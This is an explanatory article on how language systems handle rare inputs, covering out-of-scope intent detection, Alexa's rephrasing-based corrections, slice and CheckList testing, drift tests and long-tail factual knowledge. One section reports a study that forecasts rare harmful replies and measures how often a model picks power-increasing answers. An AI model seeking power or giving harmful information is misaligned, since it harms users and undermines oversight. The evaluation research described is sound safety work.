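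The most accurate classifier used BERT, a neural network that had first learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. Trained with 100 out-of-scope examples as an extra category, it chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests but caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Treating a request as out-of-scope when the highest probability fell below a threshold raised the share caught to 52.3%. Rasa, an open-source toolkit, caught the most of any system, 66%, when trained with 250 out-of-scope examples.

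Podolskiy and colleagues later got much better results on CLINC150 without training on any out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa, listed in the table, is a variant of BERT trained on more text.

| Method | AUROC | Out-of-scope requests caught when 5% of in-scope requests are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, highest probability | 91.5% | 56.1% |
| Ratio of two language models | 91.4% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa, highest probability | 97.1% | 87.5% |
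| RoBERTa, distance | 98.4% | 92.7% |

The difference from the 2019 results probably has as much to do with the threshold as with the models. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall score on a set of 3,000 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope requests. Because so few of the requests were out of scope, a threshold that rejected many in-scope requests would have lowered that score, even if it caught nearly every out-of-scope request.

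Podolskiy and colleagues found that the worst remaining errors came from wrong labels. For example, the dataset lists a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although "weather" is one of its intents. Other errors involved requests that were close to a supported feature. The detector accepted "read my friend's text message", but the assistant can only send text messages, not read them aloud. Users are quite likely to make such requests, so these errors matter more than failing to reject a question about sports.

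### What pretraining changed

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared pretrained models such as BERT with older models that had no general pretraining. They trained each model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then mixed in other kinds of text and set the threshold for rejection so that the model caught 95% of the unfamiliar text. Random guessing would then also reject 95% of the film reviews. Several older models did about as badly, and when the unfamiliar text came from internet newsgroups, they rejected nearly all the reviews. The pretrained models always did better than chance, but they still gave some unfamiliar texts very high probabilities.

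The reason for the improvement is unclear. The amount of text can't fully explain it, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while the word vectors in some of the older models came from 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse text and the training task may both help. The advantage may not be general, however. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained ones were less robust than older ones when the data was noisy.

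### When out-of-scope requests are rare

A detector's usefulness depends on what share of requests are out of scope, but AUROC does not. A detector that catches 90% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 5% of in-scope ones would be slightly worse than RoBERTa with the distance score.

| Per 1,000 requests | 2% out of scope | 20% out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
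| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | 49 of 980 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 27% | 82% |

When 2% of requests are out of scope, the assistant rejects nearly three valid requests for each out-of-scope request it catches. For 82% of its rejections to be correct, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% of valid requests to about 0.4%.

In CLINC150's test data, 18% of requests are out of scope, so results on it may look better than they would in a product where such requests are rare. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) similarly criticises some tests in its field because more than a third of their data is abnormal, while in most real settings the figure is close to zero. But out-of-scope requests aren't always rare. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and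 colleagues (2025) report that such requests make up about 68% of a test set taken from a gaming company's live chatbot.

Developers can judge a detector more directly by comparing the error among accepted requests with the answer rate, the share of requests that the assistant accepts. Suppose the assistant handles every in-scope request correctly. When 2% of requests are out of scope, the detector in the table lowers the answer rate from 100% to 93.3% and the error from 2% to 0.2%. When 20% are out of scope, it lowers the answer rate from 100% to 78% and the error from 20% to 2.6%. Each threshold gives one such pair, and plotting the pairs shows how many answers developers must give up for a given reduction in error. They might accept a low answer rate for an assistant that transfers money but not for one that plays music.

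### Using a large language model to classify requests

A large language model can classify requests without training examples. The prompt in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) lists the intents, defines an out-of-scope label and includes the earlier conversation. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compare Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a RoBERTa classifier on CLINC150 and conclude that Claude is far better at detecting out-of-scope requests.

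| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests matched to the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Answer rate, 18% out of scope | 89% | 82% |
| Error among accepted requests, 18% out of scope | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Answer rate, 2% out of scope | 99% | 95% |
| Error among accepted requests, 2% out of scope | 4.6% | 7.8% |

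Rodrigues and Vas report the first two rows. The other rows follow from those two and from their F1 scores, which combine the share of out-of-scope requests caught with the share of rejections that are correct. The last two rows also assume that each system's rates stay the same when out-of-scope requests become rarer.

When 18% of requests are out of scope, as in the test set, Claude makes fewer errors among the requests it accepts. At 2%, RoBERTa makes fewer errors and accepts more requests, because Claude confuses valid intents with one another more often, and this outweighs the few extra out-of-scope requests it catches. RoBERTa rejected almost nothing in this test. When Podolskiy and colleagues let their version of RoBERTa reject 5% of in-scope requests, it caught about as many out-of-scope requests as Claude did here. The two studies trained their classifiers differently, so this comparison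 is rough, but much of Claude's advantage may come from where the line between accepting and rejecting happened to fall.

Claude has a clearer advantage when developers add new intents. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half. It scored 0% because it could only name intents from its training. Claude needed only the new list of intents and scored 93.9%, but it took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

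Zaera and colleagues combine the two approaches. A small classifier handles most requests. When it is uncertain, it passes the request and the three most likely intents to a language model, which picks one or labels the request out of scope. They trained the language model without any out-of-scope examples by showing it ordinary requests with three wrong intents and making "out of scope" the right answer.

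They measured out-of-scope detection on requests from users of a working commercial system, sending every request to the language model. The model caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope requests, and 50.8% of its rejections were correct. These figures are much lower than Claude's on CLINC150 and are probably a better guide to what developers can expect from real users.

The share of out-of-scope requests also affects how to read newer results for distance scores. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) gives each intent two average vectors instead of one, since people may phrase the same request in different ways. The study treated some of CLINC150's intents as unknown and tested whether the system rejected them. As the share of known intents rose from 25% to 75%, the F1 score for out-of-scope detection fell from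 95% to 87%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. But with more known intents, fewer of the test requests are out of scope, and that alone lowers F1. A detector that always caught 95% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 5% of the others would have an F1 of about 97% if three-quarters of requests were out of scope, and 90% if a quarter were. Most of the reported fall could therefore come from the smaller share of out-of-scope requests in the test. With 75% of intents known, Xu and colleagues' system had the best out-of-scope F1 of the eight they compared, but its overall accuracy was 80%, while the best of the others reached 87%.

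### Learning from users who rephrase

All these scores use only the request. Alexa's engineers also looked at what users did next. If Alexa mishears "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons", it replies that it can't find the artist, and some users repeat the request more clearly. Ponnusamy and colleagues used these second attempts to find corrections, so that Alexa could replace a misheard request before acting on it.

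They collected three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the previous one. They marked a session as a failure if the user ended it with a command such as "stop", or if Alexa could not carry out the last request. They marked all other sessions as successes.

The method treats these sessions as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. Each step leads to another request, to success or to failure, and the engineers estimated the probabilities by counting. If a request occurred four times and a particular rephrasing followed once, the probability of that step is 1/4. The score for replacing request s with request t is

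score = P(success right after t) × [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + P₃(t) + …],

where P_n(t) is the probability that the user reaches t exactly n steps after s. The score is the probability that someone who starts with s ends the session successfully with t. Alexa makes the replacement with the highest score if that score is higher than the probability that s succeeds right away.

Suppose that after "play maj and dragons", 40% of attempts lead to "play imagine dragons", 10% to the same misheard request again, 5% to success and 45% to failure. The sum in brackets is 0.4 + 0.04 + 0.004 + …, or about 0.44. If "play imagine dragons" succeeds 90% of the time, the score is 0.40. This is well above 0.05, so Alexa makes the replacement.

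Human reviewers judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 replacements to be accurate. Replacements that improved the result outnumbered those that made it worse by 12 to 1. In a live test, the method reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Some replacements changed the request to something the user had not asked for. For example, "play carter five by lil wayne" became a request for "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the requested album may not have worked for part of the period, so users settled for a similar one.

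### Failures that leave no trace

The method needs enough users to find wording that works, because a user who gives up supplies none. In the example above, if only 3% of attempts, rather than 40%, led to "play imagine dragons", the score would be about 0.03. That is below 0.05, so Alexa would keep the misheard request even though the replacement would work 90% of the time.

Other failures are counted as successes because the user doesn't complain, such as when Alexa plays the wrong song and the user leaves it on or walks away. The engineers' measure of failed requests may miss these too, because it comes from a model that rates each exchange based on the user's words and Alexa's response. The 30% reduction is good evidence that Alexa made fewer of the mistakes this model can detect, but weaker evidence about mistakes that users silently tolerated.

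Replacements also distort the logs the system learns from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which is how Alexa often transcribes "play team". Once Alexa replaces it with "play team by lorde", users stop complaining, so "play theme" looks successful in the logs. The system then drops the replacement, the complaints return, and the cycle starts again. If the system instead records each replacement as if the user had said it, a bad replacement makes a good request look faulty.

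The 2022 system instead estimates the probability that a request succeeds more often with the replacement than without it, and weights the logs accordingly. In a live test that ran for nearly six weeks in six languages, it reduced failures by 23% to 31% compared with the earlier method. It still needs many examples of each replacement, and Ponnusamy and colleagues write that it performs poorly on rare or highly personal requests. If two groups of users mean different things by the same words, the system tends to use the larger group's meaning. The researchers say that in practice other parts of Alexa, which learn from individual users, handle many of these cases.

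## From 2018: tests for rare groups, rare failures and changing language

Out-of-scope detectors check requests one at a time, after users make them. Developers also want to know before release which inputs a system handles badly. They usually test the system on a random sample of inputs and measure the share it gets right, which reveals little about rare inputs.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model is right on 95% of all inputs but on only 40% of those in a certain dialect, which make up 2% of use. Researchers call a subset of inputs with a shared property a slice. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the dialect slice and everything else:

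0.98 × 96.1% + 0.02 × 40% = 95%.

The model fails on most dialect inputs, yet its overall accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below its accuracy for everyone else. If engineers raised accuracy on the dialect from 40% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point.

A test of 1,000 random inputs contains about 20 in the dialect. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n inputs is roughly

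1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For an accuracy of 40% on 20 inputs, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the true accuracy could be from 19% to 61%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 dialect inputs, or 18,500 randomly sampled inputs. Collecting dialect inputs on purpose takes much less work, but only a developer who already suspects a problem with the dialect would do it.

The overall accuracy also has a margin of error of about 1.4 points for 1,000 inputs, so a developer who fixed the dialect problem and repeated the test on new inputs could easily miss the improvement.

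### Tests for one skill at a time

Developers can also write test inputs instead of sampling them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. CheckList starts from a list of language skills, such as handling negation, names, typos and the order of events. For each skill, developers write up to three types of test. The examples below come from sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

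A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. For example, the model should rate "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. A program can generate "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences from a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment.

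A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so developers can run them on real text without knowing the correct answers. That would suit predictive text. For example, a keyboard should suggest much the same weekdays after "See you in Denver on" as after "See you in San Jose on", whichever day the user has in mind.

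In late 2019, Ribeiro's team ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to other companies. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
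| Changed opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Different place name | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Typo | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Added negative sentence | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These rates don't measure how often customers ran into the failures. If one tweet in 1,000 ends with a negation of this kind, a service that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Passing a test is also weak evidence. All three services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

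A model can score well on a slice overall and still fail on some inputs of that kind. A version of BERT trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Most negations in the reviews were probably easier or came with other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

The Microsoft team had already tested its service extensively, including on negation. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 CheckList tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. Their tests included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect negation, as in "I wish it was good".

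Ribeiro and colleagues also split 18 people into three groups of six and gave them two hours to find bugs in a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Average per person | No help | List of skills | List of skills and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

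Most of the gain came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, and with six people in each group that difference could be due to chance. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a new person who re-rated them gave nearly the same totals. The main difficulty seems to have been knowing where to look, which also limits the method, because people don't write tests for failures they haven't imagined.

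### Searching for weak slices

A program can search for weak slices without anyone suggesting them. It needs a set of inputs on which developers have marked the model's errors. If each input also has labels such as country, device and topic, the program can calculate the error rate for every combination of labels and list the worst. Without such labels, it can convert each input to a vector, as the distance-based detectors do, and group inputs with similar vectors. A person then reads the groups with the most errors and tries to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

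A search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on every kind of input, and a program checks 1,000 slices of 20 inputs each. A slice will contain one error on average. The chance of four or more is 1.6%, so about 16 slices will have an error rate of at least 20%, although the model has no weak slice. Someone who reads the inputs in one of those slices may well find a plausible explanation for the errors.

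The standard protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk at 5% across all 1,000 slices, each slice may have a risk of only 0.005%, so a slice is flagged only if it has at least seven errors. This rule would also miss most real problems. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would be flagged only 9% of the time.

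Checking the suspicious slices on new data works better. If developers collect 20 fresh inputs for each of the 16 false discoveries and again require four errors, they can expect fewer than one to pass. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would pass 59% of the time, and more often with a larger sample. But finding 20 more examples of a rare input type may be hard, especially if the program has grouped them by vector and nobody can describe what they share. The search also can't find a dialect that is missing from the test data.

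### The worst-served users

Data can also be divided by person. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets for testing how well models perform on new or rare groups. In one, a model reads an Amazon review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. The test reviews come from people who are not in the training data, with 75 from each person.

The average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues focused on the reviewer at the 10th percentile, for whom accuracy was 53.8%, lower than for about nine in ten others.

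Part of this gap is due to chance, as in a search for slices. With only 75 reviews per person, the 10th percentile would be 65.4% even if the model were equally good for everyone. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the 10th percentile, but not for the other 11.6.

The gap was nearly as wide for reviewers who did appear in the training data, with an average of 74.7% and a 10th percentile of 57.3%, so being new to the model explains little of it. Part of the gap may arise because some people write reviews that don't match their ratings. One reviewer in the data complains that a pair of shoes fades very quickly but gives it five stars. No model could predict such ratings reliably from the text, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate this cause from the model's weaknesses.

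They tried three training methods meant to make models more consistent across groups, and none raised the 10th percentile. One of the methods, which concentrates training on the group with the most errors, raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70% in another dataset. The task there is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. That dataset has a handful of known groups with many examples each, whereas the review data has more than a thousand people.

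The dataset closest to predictive text is for code completion, in which a model suggests the next word or symbol in a program. For names of classes and methods, accuracy was 75.4% on new files from projects in the training data and 67.9% on files from other projects. Programmers invent many of these names for a single project, so the drop is similar to a keyboard's lower accuracy on the names of a user's friends.

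### Text written after training

Every model is eventually used on text newer than its training data. A test that draws its training and test documents at random from the same years can't measure how newer text affects a model's predictions, because the model has already been trained on documents about the same events. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared two models that differed only in the dates of their training text. One was trained on text up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019.

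The researchers needed the up-to-date model for comparison because some months' documents are harder to predict than others. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

| Test text | Up-to-date model | Older model | Increase | Share of up-to-date model's training data from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
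| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The gap widened month by month. The last column suggests that the size of the increase depends partly on how much recent text the up-to-date model received, so 16% is not a general rate of decay for news.

Predictions got worse fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were frequent in the test news but new or much rarer in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent in a 2018 poisoning case. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, five times its overall perplexity.

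The model did much better once such a word had appeared in a document. Its perplexity was 695 for the first mention and 76 for the second, provided the first was still within the text the model could use. When the first mention was outside that text, the perplexity of the second was over 2,700. The model was in effect copying the word from the context, which is how cache models helped with "elephant" in the 1990s.

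A model with 60% more parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but the gap to the up-to-date model grew at a rate that was not significantly different. By late 2019, the small up-to-date model was better than the larger old one. An increase of 60% is modest, so this test can't rule out that a model hundreds of times larger would go out of date more slowly. Even a model that large could not learn a new prime minister's name from text written before the election.

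Lazaridou and colleagues also tried continually updating the older model as it read new documents in order. On the news test, this reduced perplexity on the 287 new words by 40%, from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity by only 1.25%. The new words made up less than 1% of the test text, so a developer looking only at the overall figure might have concluded that the updates had too little benefit to justify the effort. The updates also made the model worse at predicting older text.

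Whether an out-of-date model causes harm depends on the task. When the researchers asked models who held a certain government post in 2019, accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older. In another test, they gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009, since both could copy the answer from the article. The older model was at most a year out of date, so this result is weaker evidence about models that are several years old. Koh and colleagues likewise found no large loss of accuracy over time in predicting the sentiment of Amazon and Yelp reviews, whose language probably changes more slowly than the news.

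### Drift tests

Retraining a model costs money, so developers want to know when the inputs have changed enough to make it worthwhile. A two-sample test compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones and calculates whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Whole texts or images are too complex to compare directly, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each input to a few numbers. The method that worked best overall used the probabilities that an existing classifier assigns to each category.

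For the banking assistant with three intents, those numbers are the probabilities of "balance", "transfer" and "lost card". The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one intent at a time. For every value z between 0 and 1, it compares the share of old requests with a probability of at most z, F_old(z), with the same share for new requests, F_new(z), and finds the largest difference:

D = largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

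Suppose the model gives "balance" a probability of at most 0.5 for 30% of old requests and 45% of new ones, and the difference is smaller at every other cutoff. Then D is 0.15. With 1,000 requests in each sample and a Bonferroni correction for the three intents, the test reports drift when D is above about 0.07, so it detects this change. With 100 requests in each sample, the limit is about 0.22, so the test misses the same change.

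In experiments with images, this method detected 47% of the simulated shifts when given 100 new images, 70% when given 1,000 and 79% when given 10,000. When a shift affected only one image in ten, it detected 25%, 54% and 66%. A drift test therefore has much the same weakness as average accuracy. A change in 2% of inputs will usually be too small to detect without a very large sample.

Drift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The drift test correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even detected drift between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets should be interchangeable. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right, which makes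 no difference to a classifier.

Harm can also occur without drift in the inputs, as when an election changes the answer to a familiar question. If a keyboard has served speakers of a dialect badly since its release, nothing changes from month to month, so comparing old and new inputs won't reveal the problem. A test based on a classifier's probabilities can also miss a real change. If customers start asking about a new type of savings account and the classifier treats these requests as ordinary questions about balances, the probabilities may look normal even though all the answers are wrong.

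So developers still need correct answers for some of the new inputs. In the image experiments, labelling only the most typical inputs, between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the total, was enough for a good estimate of accuracy.

### What a test with no failures proves

Some failures are serious enough that even a very low rate is too high, such as a chat assistant that gives a user another person's private details. Suppose developers test 10,000 random requests and find no such failure. If each request has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in N tests is

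(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%. A rate just below that would cause nearly 30,000 failures a day in a system handling 100 million daily requests.

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real requests, to be 95% confident that failures average fewer than one a day. The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

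### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A chat assistant can give different replies to the same request, so a test that tries a request once will nearly always miss a bad reply that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a bad reply to each test request, not just whether one occurred. They use the highest probabilities to predict what will happen with many more requests.

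Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. It is a rough estimate of the highest probability among n requests. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n it follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values of many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the probabilities.

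In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, which is a factor of 2/3. The next two values, for 10,000 and 100,000 requests, are 2.67 and 1.78.

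| Number of requests | Q(n) | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the developers had sampled only one reply to each of the 1,000 test requests, they would almost certainly have seen no failure. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that causes a bad reply about once in every 60 attempts.

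Many small probabilities can also add up. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n).

If 100,000 requests each have a probability of one in 100,000, this chance is 63%, although no single request looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts are

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They compared forecasts made from small samples of these requests with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%.

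The remaining forecasts could be very far off. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of the ten highest.

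A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how likely it was to choose an undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions, for example one that would increase its own power. Forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in cases where no set of instructions in the small sample had made the undesirable answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in these cases, because testing has not revealed the problem.

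Most of the experiments on harmful information measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can calculate in a single step. But a model can express the same information in many ways. To cover them all, the researchers had to generate at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and search them for a keyword. Forecasts in this smaller experiment were also fairly accurate, with 75% correctly predicting whether any request would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

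The method assumes that real requests come from the same source as the test requests. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same collection. But real users change their requests as they learn what a model can do, and people who want harmful information try new wordings when the old ones fail. The fit also depends on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can change the forecast considerably. The test may also be too small for those ten to follow the pattern of extreme values.

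The largest forecasts in the study covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. A developer who tests 1,000 requests for a service that handles 100 million a day would need a forecast covering 100,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but did not test this, since checking such a forecast would take millions or billions of requests. Developers must also specify the bad reply in advance and have a program that can recognise it, so the method can estimate how often a known type of failure will occur but can't discover a new one.

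## From 2022: large language models and rare facts

Gboard has a fixed dictionary and Alexa has a fixed list of intents, but the large language model behind a chat assistant has neither limit. It works with pieces of words, so it can accept any surname, misspelling or request and write a reply. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that rare names and words from smaller languages break into long strings of pieces, which are harder to learn from.

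When asked where a little-known poet was born, a large language model can spell the name of any city, and it will often give one whether or not it has learned the answer. In older systems, missing coverage often left a visible sign, such as an empty list of suggestions, but in a chat assistant it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

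In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents mention it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that named both Dante and Florence. To find the names, they ran a name-recognition program on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

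A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counts of matching documents are therefore rough, but accuracy followed them closely. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents matched and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

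Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder by testing people who had the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on questions about the rarest facts. So the questions are not harder to understand, although this doesn't test whether the facts are harder to remember.

The researchers also ran an experiment to test for cause and effect. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted every matching document and trained a second model on the remaining 70% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models differed little on questions with few matching documents, because the first had seldom answered those correctly either. The experiment is good evidence that more documents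 improve knowledge of common facts, but it had little room to show any effect for rare ones.

Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. By extending this line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. BLOOM would have to be thousands of times larger to reach even the lower figure. The line fits the data closely, but the models used to fit it differ in size by a factor of only about 300.

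Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more data would help much. They compared five text collections and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another collection would mostly add documents about facts that the model already got right.

### When looking it up helps

A model can also look facts up through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions such as who directed a certain film. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

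Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered about a third of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular, it scored 19%, and a model with six billion parameters scored 15%. Even these scores include some correct guesses, since a name can suggest a person's nationality.

Mallen and colleagues then gave GPT-3 one Wikipedia paragraph for each question, chosen by a search program called Contriever.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
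|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also turned correct answers into wrong ones for 10% of the questions. In most of those cases, an unhelpful paragraph from the search had misled the model. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects and could lower accuracy on well-known ones, whose details GPT-3 had often memorised. For nearly nine in ten of the questions that GPT-3 still got wrong with retrieval, the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer, so better search would have helped more than a better model.

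The researchers therefore used retrieval only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. It also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. However, a famous subject can have obscure details, such as the name of Napoleon's tailor, and page views would overstate the model's chance of answering questions about them correctly.

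### What newer models remember

GPT-3 and BLOOM are several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall.

To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to just before the answer and asked it to continue. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts. To test recall, they left out the article and asked four questions, two of them in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get all four right more than half the time.

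By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate text before it answers. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above.

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
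| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had therefore stored, and could recall with reasoning, about 79% of the rarer facts and 95% of the popular ones. GPT-3's 19% on PopQA came from different questions, but Calderon and colleagues used a stricter standard, so much of the improvement is probably real.

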